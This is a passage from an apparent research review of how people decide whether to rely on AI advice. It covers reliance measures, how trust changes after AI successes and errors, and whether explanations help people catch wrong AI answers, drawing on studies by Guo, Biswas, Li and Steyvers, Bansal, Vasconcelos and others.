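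Suppose that, of the 50 disagreements in the hundred questions above, 25 concern history, where the AI is right in 20, and 25 concern sport, where it is right in 10. An ideal decision-maker who knows this sides with the AI on history and with the person's first answer on sport. This gives 20 correct answers on history and 15 on sport, plus the 40 that both had right, for a benchmark of 75. Always choosing the AI gives the baseline of 70.

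The real person chose the AI in 20 of the 50 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker limited to 20 such choices would make them all on history questions and expect to get 16 right. They would keep the first answer on the other 5 history questions, getting 1 right, and on all the sport questions, getting 15 right. Adding the 40 shared answers gives a total of 72, compared with the real person's 70. The reliance loss is (75 − 72)/5 = 0.6 and the discrimination loss is (72 − 70)/5 = 0.4.

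Measuring loss in results rather than in reliance rates gives harmless errors little weight. If the AI and the person are both guessing, every reliance level produces the same score, so an unusual level adds no loss.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People relied on the AI more than was ideal, but the reliance loss was very small. Most of the lost accuracy came from people misjudging which questions to adopt the AI's answers on. Lowering their general trust in that AI would therefore have gained little, although Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance kept explanations from helping.

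In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgements to the AI's. Such an experiment can hardly show people and AI together outperforming the AI alone, whatever cue the designers add.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every task is a different text. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew the observed results in advance, which sets an unrealistically high standard and can inflate the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. Their framework also requires the person's own answer, so researchers applying it to delegation would have to estimate how well people would have done on the tasks they handed over.

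### Why the same reliance can give different results

People who rely on an AI equally often can make decisions of very different quality. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out the range of possible results for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If those are the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person instead rejects three right ones and follows the rest, only four decisions are correct, so accuracy can range from 40% to 100% at the same reliance rate.

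A person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This is lower than the 0.64 in the earlier example because rejecting a yes-or-no recommendation means giving the opposite answer, which is correct only when the AI is wrong.

A person can get every decision right only by following the AI exactly as often as it is right, which helps explain the appeal of matching the two rates. Schoeffer and colleagues accordingly count a higher rate of following as over-reliance and a lower one as under-reliance. But matching is a by-product of perfect judgement, and copying the rate without that judgement lowers accuracy. A person who can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones gets 70% of decisions right by following all of them and 58% by matching.

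The same accuracy can also come from different behaviour. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and people without explanations follow a random half of its recommendations and get 50% of decisions right. One explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but only the first explanation makes people better at judging the AI. A study that reported only accuracy would rate the two explanations as equally good.

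People who follow too few of an AI's recommendations can't outperform it, however good their judgement. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they have to follow more than 80% of its recommendations to do better. Luck can also look like skill in small samples. If seven of ten recommendations are right, someone who follows seven at random has about an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

A study's procedure can change both how much people rely on an AI and how well they do so. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which some people classified images before seeing the AI's answer. The reliance rate of those who answered first was closer to the AI's accuracy than that of people who saw its answer at once, but their decisions were less accurate. Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment on predicting re-arrest, where answering first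 reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss. Many measures require people to answer first, which may alter the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

### Different verdicts on the same choices

The hundred questions in the example show how far the measures can diverge.

| What researchers compare | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final answers that match the AI's, and the AI's accuracy | 70% and 70% | Calibrated |
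| Wrong AI answers accepted and right ones rejected, over all questions | 50% and 21% | Mainly over-reliance |
| The same, over disagreements only | 25% and 50% | Mainly under-reliance |
| Share of disagreements in which the person chose the AI, and the ideal share | 40% and 50% | Under-reliance |

The second and third rows conflict because of the ten questions that both the person and the AI got wrong. The second row includes them as over-reliance, although the AI misled no one. The forty questions that both got right also make under-reliance look rare. The last two rows are more useful to a designer who wants to know what a cue should change, because they cover only the questions on which the AI's answer could have made a difference.

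Two other scores do not require a first answer. Sensitivity, or *d*′, comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signals from noise. It is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of the AI's successes on which the person relies, *F* is the corresponding share of its failures, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who can't tell successes from failures scores 0. Someone who delegates 84% of the tasks the AI would get right and 50% of those it would get wrong scores about 1, and so does someone who delegates 50% and 16%. The second person is more cautious but equally good at telling which tasks the AI would get right.

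Fukuchi and Yamada used an F-score to judge workers' choices. The score combines precision, the share of delegated tasks that the AI gets right, with recall, the share of the tasks the AI would get right that the person delegates. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Neither score accounts for the person's own ability. A worker who read all sixty images correctly without help would get an F-score of zero, while one who always clicked "AI" would score about 0.67 despite getting half the images wrong.

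### What studies report

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, that aimed to measure appropriate reliance objectively. The measures overlap, and many studies used several.

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance: accepting wrong advice | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
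| Under-reliance: rejecting correct advice | 8 |
| How often the final decision agrees with the AI | 8 |
| How often people change their first answer | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer differed from the AI's | 5 |

Twenty of the studies had people answer first and then revise, so the evidence is mostly about whether people adopt the AI's advice. Twenty studies used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI.

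Agreement is an especially weak measure of reliance because people may agree with an AI without being influenced by it. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four diagnostic studies. Final decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied widely. For MRI scans, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice were about seven times the odds of switching to the right one.

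Campagner and colleagues also criticize Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance for ignoring the rejection of wrong advice. This is a fair objection to the reliance level alone, but the full framework captures failures to reject wrong advice as part of the discrimination loss.

### Measuring a whole series

Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance separately for each interaction and few track how it changes over time. An average across all interactions can hide these changes. Someone who delegates the first ten of forty tasks and then stops has the same reliance rate as someone who delegates every fourth task, but the first person may have stopped because a failure reduced their confidence. Researchers therefore need to report reliance by stage, with enough trials in each stage for a stable estimate.

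Researchers also need to know what would have happened if the person had made the other choice. Fukuchi and Yamada's program reads every image, even when the worker types the answer, so it can record whether the AI would have been right. It is harder to find out how well the worker would have done on the images they delegated. Researchers could make people do a random sample of tasks alone, but this would also give them practice and new evidence about their own ability.

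The ideal decision-maker used for comparison should know only what the person could have learned by that trial. The person in the earlier example who stopped delegating after one failure under-relied from the second trial on, compared with someone who knew the AI's true success rate. But they may have made no mistake on the second trial compared with someone who had seen only the same failure. A good learner might still delegate a few more tasks to find out how good the AI is, despite the risk of wrong answers. A measure that scores each trial separately would count those choices as over-reliance.

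## How people revise their beliefs after the AI succeeds or fails

People who watch an AI succeed and fail usually revise their beliefs about it in the right direction, but slowly. They also carry expectations from one kind of task to another. The most detailed evidence comes from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who asked 240 US adults about their beliefs after every trial. Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200 trials: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures.

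The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture questions. The tasks came in random order. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had answered themselves, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next trial right and how confident they were in themselves.

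### Carrying a belief into a new task

Participants carried over part of their belief from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 points higher than others' at the end of a task started the next one about 3 points higher.

Part of this link may reflect lasting differences between people, since someone who thinks well of machines will rate the AI highly in every task. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started with a belief about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10, too little to distinguish from zero. That comparison probably underestimates the carry-over, because each person changed tasks only twice. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it high too, and then start the third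 task lower.

The random order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence that experience with the AI carries over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher the AI's actual accuracy was in one task, people's starting belief in the next was 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just done the picture questions would therefore start about 5 points higher than someone who had just done the grammar task. The figure of 3 points per 10 probably also includes differences in outlook.

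Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response to a new task. This is debatable, because a person who knows that one AI handles all three tasks can reasonably take its record in the first as a hint about the second. The hint was misleading here because the researchers had given the AI very different accuracies across the tasks. Participants had little other information. Those who had finished the previous task with the same belief began the next with about the same belief, whichever of the three tasks it was, so nobody seems to have guessed that this AI would be bad at grammar and good with pictures. The researchers suggest showing the AI's reliability separately for each kind of task.

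### Slow revision

Biswas and colleagues compared how far people's beliefs shifted after each result with the shift that the updating rule prescribes. A slope of 1 would mean that people followed the rule, and a slope of 0 would mean that the results didn't change their beliefs. The slope was 0.52. Other ways of estimating how firmly people held their beliefs gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

At that speed, ten trials may be too few to correct a bad first guess. Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases. After three successes and seven failures, the rule would lower their belief to 50%. If they move only half as far, they end up at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%. If they think their own chance of success is 55%, they will still delegate the next sentence, whereas under the rule they would do it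 themselves.

The psychologist Ward Edwards described this kind of under-reaction in 1968 and called it conservatism. In this experiment, however, the benchmark depends largely on participants' own predictions of how they would react to a right or wrong answer. The slope therefore means, roughly, that people changed their beliefs half as much as they had predicted. When asked to imagine a wrong answer, people may overestimate how much it would change their beliefs, in which case some of the apparent under-reaction comes from the question.

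### Reports that do not move

An average of half the prescribed shift could mean that all beliefs shift half as far as they should, or that some shift a lot and others not at all. In their later reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback, and another 9% changed by less than five points. Under the updating rule, only about 5% would have stayed the same.

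The slope depends heavily on whether the unmoved reports are included. A "series" in the table is one person's ten trials of one task.

| Reports included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All | 0.494 |
| All except series that "no change" describes best | 0.682 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 |

Selecting the reports that moved also selects the strongest reactions, so the last figure, though close to 1, does not show that people who revise their beliefs do so almost perfectly. Suppose the rule prescribes a drop of 6 points after each of two failures, but a person's belief drops by only 3 points each time. If they move the slider only when it is at least 6 points from their belief, their first report stays the same and their second drops by 6. The slope among moved reports would be 1, although the person's belief fell by only half the prescribed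 amount after each failure.

A person's reported belief may stay the same for several reasons. The belief itself may not have changed, or it may have changed too little for the person to bother moving the slider. Some people round to the nearest ten, so they report both 68 and 72 as 70. Others may have tired of answering the same question thirty times. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so Biswas and colleagues describe their finding as one about reported beliefs.

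Some of this lack of revision does look like a failure to learn. Participants who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in any of the thirty trials received feedback that was, on average, just as surprising as everyone else's. Both groups' estimates started about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. By the end of a task, the gap had narrowed to 21 points for the other participants but was still 30 for those who never revised.

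Surprise was the best predictor of whether people changed their reported belief about the AI's accuracy. The researchers estimate that someone who believes the AI is right 90% of the time has nearly three times the odds of changing their report after a failure as after a success. AI literacy and general trust in automation did not predict which series of reports stayed the same. People changed their reports at similar rates on trials they delegated (30%) and trials they kept (33%).

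### From belief to delegation

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which operators were more likely to accept automated advice that they judged to be more reliable.

Biswas and colleagues estimated the effects of belief about the AI and self-confidence together. As each rating goes from 0 to 100, the log-odds of delegating rise by 1.92 for belief and fall by 1.54 for self-confidence. A belief rating 10 points higher would raise a person's chance of delegating from 50% to about 55%, while a self-confidence rating 10 points higher would lower it from 50% to about 46%. The researchers write in their introduction that self-confidence did not matter once they had controlled for belief, but their results show that it did.

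The coefficients have opposite signs and similar sizes, as expected if people compare the AI with themselves. But these participants' choices changed much more gradually than the abrupt switch the classic rule implies. If an undecided person's belief rose from 50 to 90, their chance of delegating would rise only to about 68%.

People with the same stated belief also delegated picture questions far more often than grammar questions, and the gap was as large as a 65-point difference in stated belief would predict. The researchers had not matched the tasks for difficulty, so participants may have found some harder to do themselves. Since some reported beliefs did not change, people may also have noticed that the AI was nearly always right about the pictures but left the slider where it was. They would then delegate more than their stated beliefs predict, because their ratings would not reflect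 what they had learned.

### Learning what a confidence figure means

When an AI shows its confidence in each answer, people can learn both its overall success rate and how often it is right when it reports, say, 80% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 online participants over 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately whether their judgment was right, and earned one cent if it was.

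The display contained equal numbers of dots, so looking harder did not help. The AI was right on half the trials, so always calling it correct would not help either. Only the confidence figure was useful, and its meaning differed between four groups. A participant who knew the best rule for their group could judge 97% of the answers correctly.

| Confidence figures | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
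|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI got better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, when they still accepted 92% of its right answers. By the end, they did as well as the group whose AI gave standard confidence figures.

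Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence *g* into their own estimate *v* of its chance of being right:

log-odds(*v*) = *k* + *w* × log-odds(*g*)

On the log-odds scale, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. Baseline trust, *k*, raises or lowers every estimate. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, determines how much difference the figure makes, and a negative *w* means that the person treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the prediction error *d*, which is the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus *v*:

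new *k* = *k* + (learning rate for *k*) × *d*

new *w* = *w* + (learning rate for *w*) × *d* × log-odds(*g*)

Each person has separate learning rates for trials on which the AI was right and trials on which it was wrong.

At the start, the average participant had a *k* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so they would take a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right, and 90% to mean 89%. If the AI then got an answer wrong at 90% confidence, *k* would drop to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59, at the average learning rates in the overconfident group. The participant would then read 50% as 55% and 90% as 82%, so a single confident mistake would lower their trust in all the AI's answers.

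Over 50 trials, baseline trust in the overconfident group fell so far that participants took the AI's stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 13% chance that it was right. Participants in the underconfident group came to take the same figure to mean about a 92% chance. Sensitivity also rose steeply in the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups, meaning that participants learned to respond more strongly to differences in the AI's stated confidence.

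Reversed confidence figures were much harder to learn to use. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last twenty trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group. Their average sensitivity had dropped to almost zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one. According to the model, the successful participants changed their sensitivity much faster, especially after the AI's errors. This is close to restating that they learned, and it doesn't explain why the others did not.

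The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements and reproduced the groups' learning curves, although Li and Steyvers had fitted it to those same data. The task also made learning unusually easy, because the AI's confidence differed greatly between right and wrong answers and participants got immediate feedback on every trial. Participants could not do the task themselves, so the experiment does not show whether they would have delegated well. It does show that people can correct for a consistently overconfident or underconfident AI, given enough feedback, but have more trouble when they must abandon the assumption that higher confidence means higher accuracy.

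### Do errors count for more than successes?

Many researchers have suggested that people lose more trust in an AI when it errs than they gain when it succeeds. The idea draws heavily on Dietvorst and colleagues' research on algorithm aversion. In the first of their five studies, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make fifteen forecasts and saw the results. Others made fifteen forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

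People who had not seen any forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen it make forecasts rated it at 2.49. Making forecasts and seeing the results lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet across the studies, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and almost twice as large in forecasts about air traffic.

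This finding compares how people judge a model and a human. It does not compare the effects of errors and successes, because everyone who watched the model saw both good and bad forecasts. Their confidence may have dropped because they had expected the model to do better. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* gives a similar explanation, that people expect machines to be perfect and so take any error as a sign of a basic flaw, while they blame human errors on circumstances. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found another reason in seven preregistered studies. People tended to avoid algorithms that had made mistakes because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Later work has found that reactions to errors vary more than the early results implied. *The guarded engagement loop* lists several factors that may affect these reactions,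 including the type of task, the person's expertise and whether they can check the output.

People can react more strongly to an AI's errors than to its successes even when they give both the same weight. Suppose someone follows the updating rule exactly and believes, with the weight of ten cases, that the AI is right 90% of the time. A failure lowers their belief by about 8 points, while a success raises it by less than 1. Each result counts as one case, but the failure is much further from what the person expected. Evidence of unequal treatment therefore has to show that errors change beliefs more than equally surprising successes do.

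The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues comes close to testing whether people revise their beliefs more after a failure than after an equally surprising success. When successes and failures were equally far from a person's belief, the odds that the person would change their rating were 12% lower after a success. A model with different learning rates for good and bad news also best described 26% of the series of ratings, more than any other model except "no change". But that model allows either kind of news to count for more, so its fit doesn't show that failures do. In simulations of people who learned this way, the method picked the right model only 40% of the time. Some participants may also have had little room to raise an already high rating.

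How much an error reduces trust in an AI may depend on whether it hurts the person who relied on the AI. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Those who moved towards the AI's prediction and did worse as a result trusted its next piece of advice less. This happened only among participants who saw the true outcomes, since the others could not tell that the advice had hurt them.

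Other recent results do not fit the view that people react harshly to an AI's errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 each time it succeeded. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

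| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if people expected the same success rate again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

If people cared only about their average winnings, as the last column assumes, four extra errors should have lowered bids by 20 cents, but they lowered them by only 6. This looks more like slow revision than punishment. However, everyone saw at least one error, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the first. Bids were low after a single error. That error may have caused most of the reduction, but participants may also have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions for the tool.

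Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, because a failure at something easy is more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Repeated errors may matter more than a single one. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. The robot apologized for its mistakes, which may have helped. Successes raised trust more, and failures lowered it less, when the robot delivered things than when it gave information.

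In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the imbalance between errors and successes reversed depending on whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust had a learning rate of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. Surprise alone does not explain the reversal, because the model already adjusted for how far each result was from the person's estimate. Li and Steyvers think that people learn most from the results that best expose an AI's particular bias, such as a wrong answer at 90% confidence from an overconfident AI or a right answer at 30% confidence from an underconfident one.

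## How an explanation changes a single decision

An explanation can change a choice before the person learns whether the AI was right. Suppose an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default and gives a low income as the reason. The loan officer might react in any of four ways:

- She compares the reason with the application, finds that the AI dropped a zero from the income, and rejects the prediction.
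- She has no way to check the figure, but in her experience predictions based on income usually hold up, so she gives this one a better chance than most.
- She realises that she never looked at the income, and becomes less sure of her own judgement.
- She does not follow the reasoning but is impressed that the AI has any.

These four routes predict different behaviour when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

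| Route | Acceptance of right AI answers | Acceptance of wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer | Rises | Falls |
| Judging the AI's chances | Rises, if the sign she uses tracks accuracy | Falls, on the same condition |
| Losing self-confidence | Rises | Rises |
| Being impressed | Rises | Rises |

After seeing an explanation, people may accept the AI's advice more often because they have lost confidence in themselves or because they have a better impression of the AI, and acceptance rates don't show which. To separate the two, researchers have to ask people how well they expect themselves and the AI to do. The difference matters because a person who learns which tasks they are bad at can delegate those and keep the rest, while a person who is merely impressed will rely on the AI more for every task.

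### Early results on persuasion

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI alone 87%, while people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more will look like an improvement.

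Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the admission questions.

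On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighting was added. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly persuade people whether or not the AI is right. On book reviews, however, highlighting improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books, and that they may have learned to be wary because they got feedback after every review.

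The law questions were a hard test for explanations because readers had little chance of recognising a wrong answer by poor reasoning. The researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for incorrect answers themselves, matching the book's tone and concision. The result shows how persuasive a well-made argument for a wrong answer can be, but an AI whose reasoning is visibly flawed when it is wrong might mislead people less.

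Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which gave reasons for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve. On the reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence answers were right, so people who doubted them all could easily reject more right answers than wrong ones. Even so, 70% of people who judged beer reviews with an expert-written version of these explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence figure.

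Schemmer and colleagues got a more favourable result in their experiment on fake hotel reviews. Half of the 200 participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, the highlights raised the share of AI answers they adopted (relative AI reliance) from 30% to 39%. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the share of AI answers they rejected (relative self-reliance) went from 72% to 69%, a drop that could be due to chance.

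The data are too imprecise to rule out that highlighting simply made people follow the AI more. The researchers conclude otherwise because that would also have lowered relative self-reliance. But each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so a general rise of 6 points in switching to the AI's answer would fit both results. The two ratios add up to 1.01 without highlighting and 1.08 with it. A sum of 1 means that people cannot tell right AI answers from wrong ones, so highlighting helped them tell the difference only a little, if at all.

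Trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups, which is evidence against the idea that highlighting impressed people. People who trusted the AI more did adopt more of its answers, both right and wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about self-confidence because, according to the text, explanations increased people's confidence after the advice, but the published averages show a smaller increase with explanations than without.

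### The cost of checking

Checking takes effort, and people may decide that it is not worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of such a decision. In a simple version of their argument, a right answer is worth *V* to the person, the AI is right with probability *p*, and checking costs an effort *c* but always reveals the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth *p* × *V* on average, and checking is worth *V* − *c*. Checking therefore pays only if

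*c* < (1 − *p*) × *V*

If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worthwhile only if the effort is less than a fifth of the value of a right answer. At 98% accuracy, the limit is a fiftieth. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it lowers the effort of checking from above this limit to below it. The explanation changes nothing if the task is so easy that people would check anyway. It also changes nothing if reading it takes as much work as doing the task, which Vasconcelos and colleagues believe was the case in many earlier experiments.

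In one study, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. For half of the 340 participants in the first experiment, the program also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

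Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. In later experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to use. For example, a highlighted path takes less work to follow than a written list of turns ("left, up, right"). Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

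These experiments show that explanations can help people reject wrong answers even when nothing pushes them to think harder. But the mazes and the law questions differed in more than the effort they required. Every wrong path in the mazes contained a visible error, while the arguments for wrong legal answers were written to be convincing. Making an explanation easy to check helps only if it contains an error people can find. Real explanations probably fall between the two, since an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a poor reason for a right one.

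### Trust and responsibility

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked at why explanations might lead people to accept wrong answers. For each of twelve used cars, 200 people judged whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much the car's main features had contributed to the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time, and participants got no feedback.

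The AI's advice made participants less accurate overall. On average, each participant abandoned a right judgement for a wrong AI verdict 1.0 times and corrected a wrong judgement 0.6 times. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible. Both views were associated with more harmful switches. But among people with the same views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. In the fitted model, this protective link has a strength of −0.26 and the two harmful ones add up to 0.43, so greater perceived transparency went with more harmful switches overall. In the model, neither perceived competence nor responsibility had a comparable link to helpful switches.

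A person who holds the AI responsible for an outcome has less reason to look for mistakes, even if they do not think the AI is especially good.

The evidence that explanations themselves caused harm is much weaker. They raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.19), and transparency had an overall link of 0.17 with harmful switches. Multiplying the two gives a tiny effect of about 0.03. In the direct comparison, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the twelve cars, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have called the AI competent because they had followed it. The study by Matschak and colleagues is therefore better evidence about which attitudes accompany over-reliance than about the effects of explanations.

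### Knowing one's own limits

The experiments discussed so far all showed people the AI's answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) hid it, so participants had to delegate without being able to check it. Before the tasks began, the researchers explained how the AI worked in general. Graphs showed, for example, how its predicted price for an apartment changed with size or age.

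Such an explanation can help even if it doesn't change people's opinion of the AI. Suppose an AI gets 70% of both easy and hard cases right. A person gets 80% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones right, and there are equally many of each. If they believe they are right 75% of the time on both, they handle every case themselves and get 65% right. If an explanation lowers their estimate for the hard cases to 60%, they delegate those, and the overall share of correct answers rises to 75%. If it lowers their estimate to 60% for all cases, they delegate everything, and the share is 70%.

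In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments each. In the second, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. The researchers recruited 200 of these workers and kept 152 after removing inattentive ones. In both experiments, a random half saw the explanation and nobody got feedback until the end. Participants also had to make their own prediction for every case they delegated, so delegating did not save them time.

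| Measure | Estate agents, without and with explanation | Finance workers, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of own success rate | 43 and 29 points | 12 and 4 points |
| Expected accuracy of the AI | 64% and 69% | 70% and 69% |
| Share of cases delegated | 41% and 54% | 54% and 59% |
| Final result | Average error of €335,000 and €184,000 | 63% and 66% correct |

The explanation made estate agents less overconfident. Those who saw it expected to price 44% of apartments to within 10% of the asking price, but succeeded with 14%. Those who didn't see it expected 54% and succeeded with 11%. The agents who saw the explanation also expected slightly more of the AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

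The researchers also checked whether the explanation had simply taught people to predict prices better. For one apartment, agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any details. If they had learned to price better, their predictions should have improved here too, but they did not. Predictions improved only when agents could look at the apartment first and judge whether they could price it well.

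The estate agents' error fell sharply, but almost anything that made them delegate more would have lowered it, because the AI's average error was only about €114,000. Bansal and colleagues raised the same problem with earlier studies. The loan experiment is a better test of whether people delegated the right cases, because the researchers had already measured how well other people did on each loan. The explanation lowered participants' confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on the hard loans, which people got right 46% of the time, and from 69.8% to 66.2% on the easy ones. Delegation rose significantly only for the hard loans.

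People got only slightly better at telling which loans were too hard for them. The gap in their confidence between easy and hard loans grew from 2 points to 5, while the gap in their actual success was 34 points.

The explanation may also have led people to delegate more by increasing their trust in the AI. Estate agents who saw it rated their trust almost one point higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimate that this increase in trust accounted for about 31% of the rise in delegation, compared with 23% for more accurate self-confidence. Trust did not explain why the agents chose better cases to delegate. In the loan experiment, changes in self-confidence accounted for essentially all of the rise in delegation.

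Confidence fell mainly among participants in the loan task who said the AI's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues infer that people doubt themselves when an explanation reveals something they had overlooked. This is plausible, but they grouped participants by an answer they gave after seeing the explanation. People who already tended to doubt themselves may have been quicker to notice differences.

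### Delegation and adoption in the same teams

Gor and colleagues ran a quiz tournament that is unusual because they recorded both delegation and adoption in the same people. In 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. The researchers count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The 387 are recorded answers to buzzer questions, each marked with whether the AI was muted, but teams muted an AI only about 150 times.

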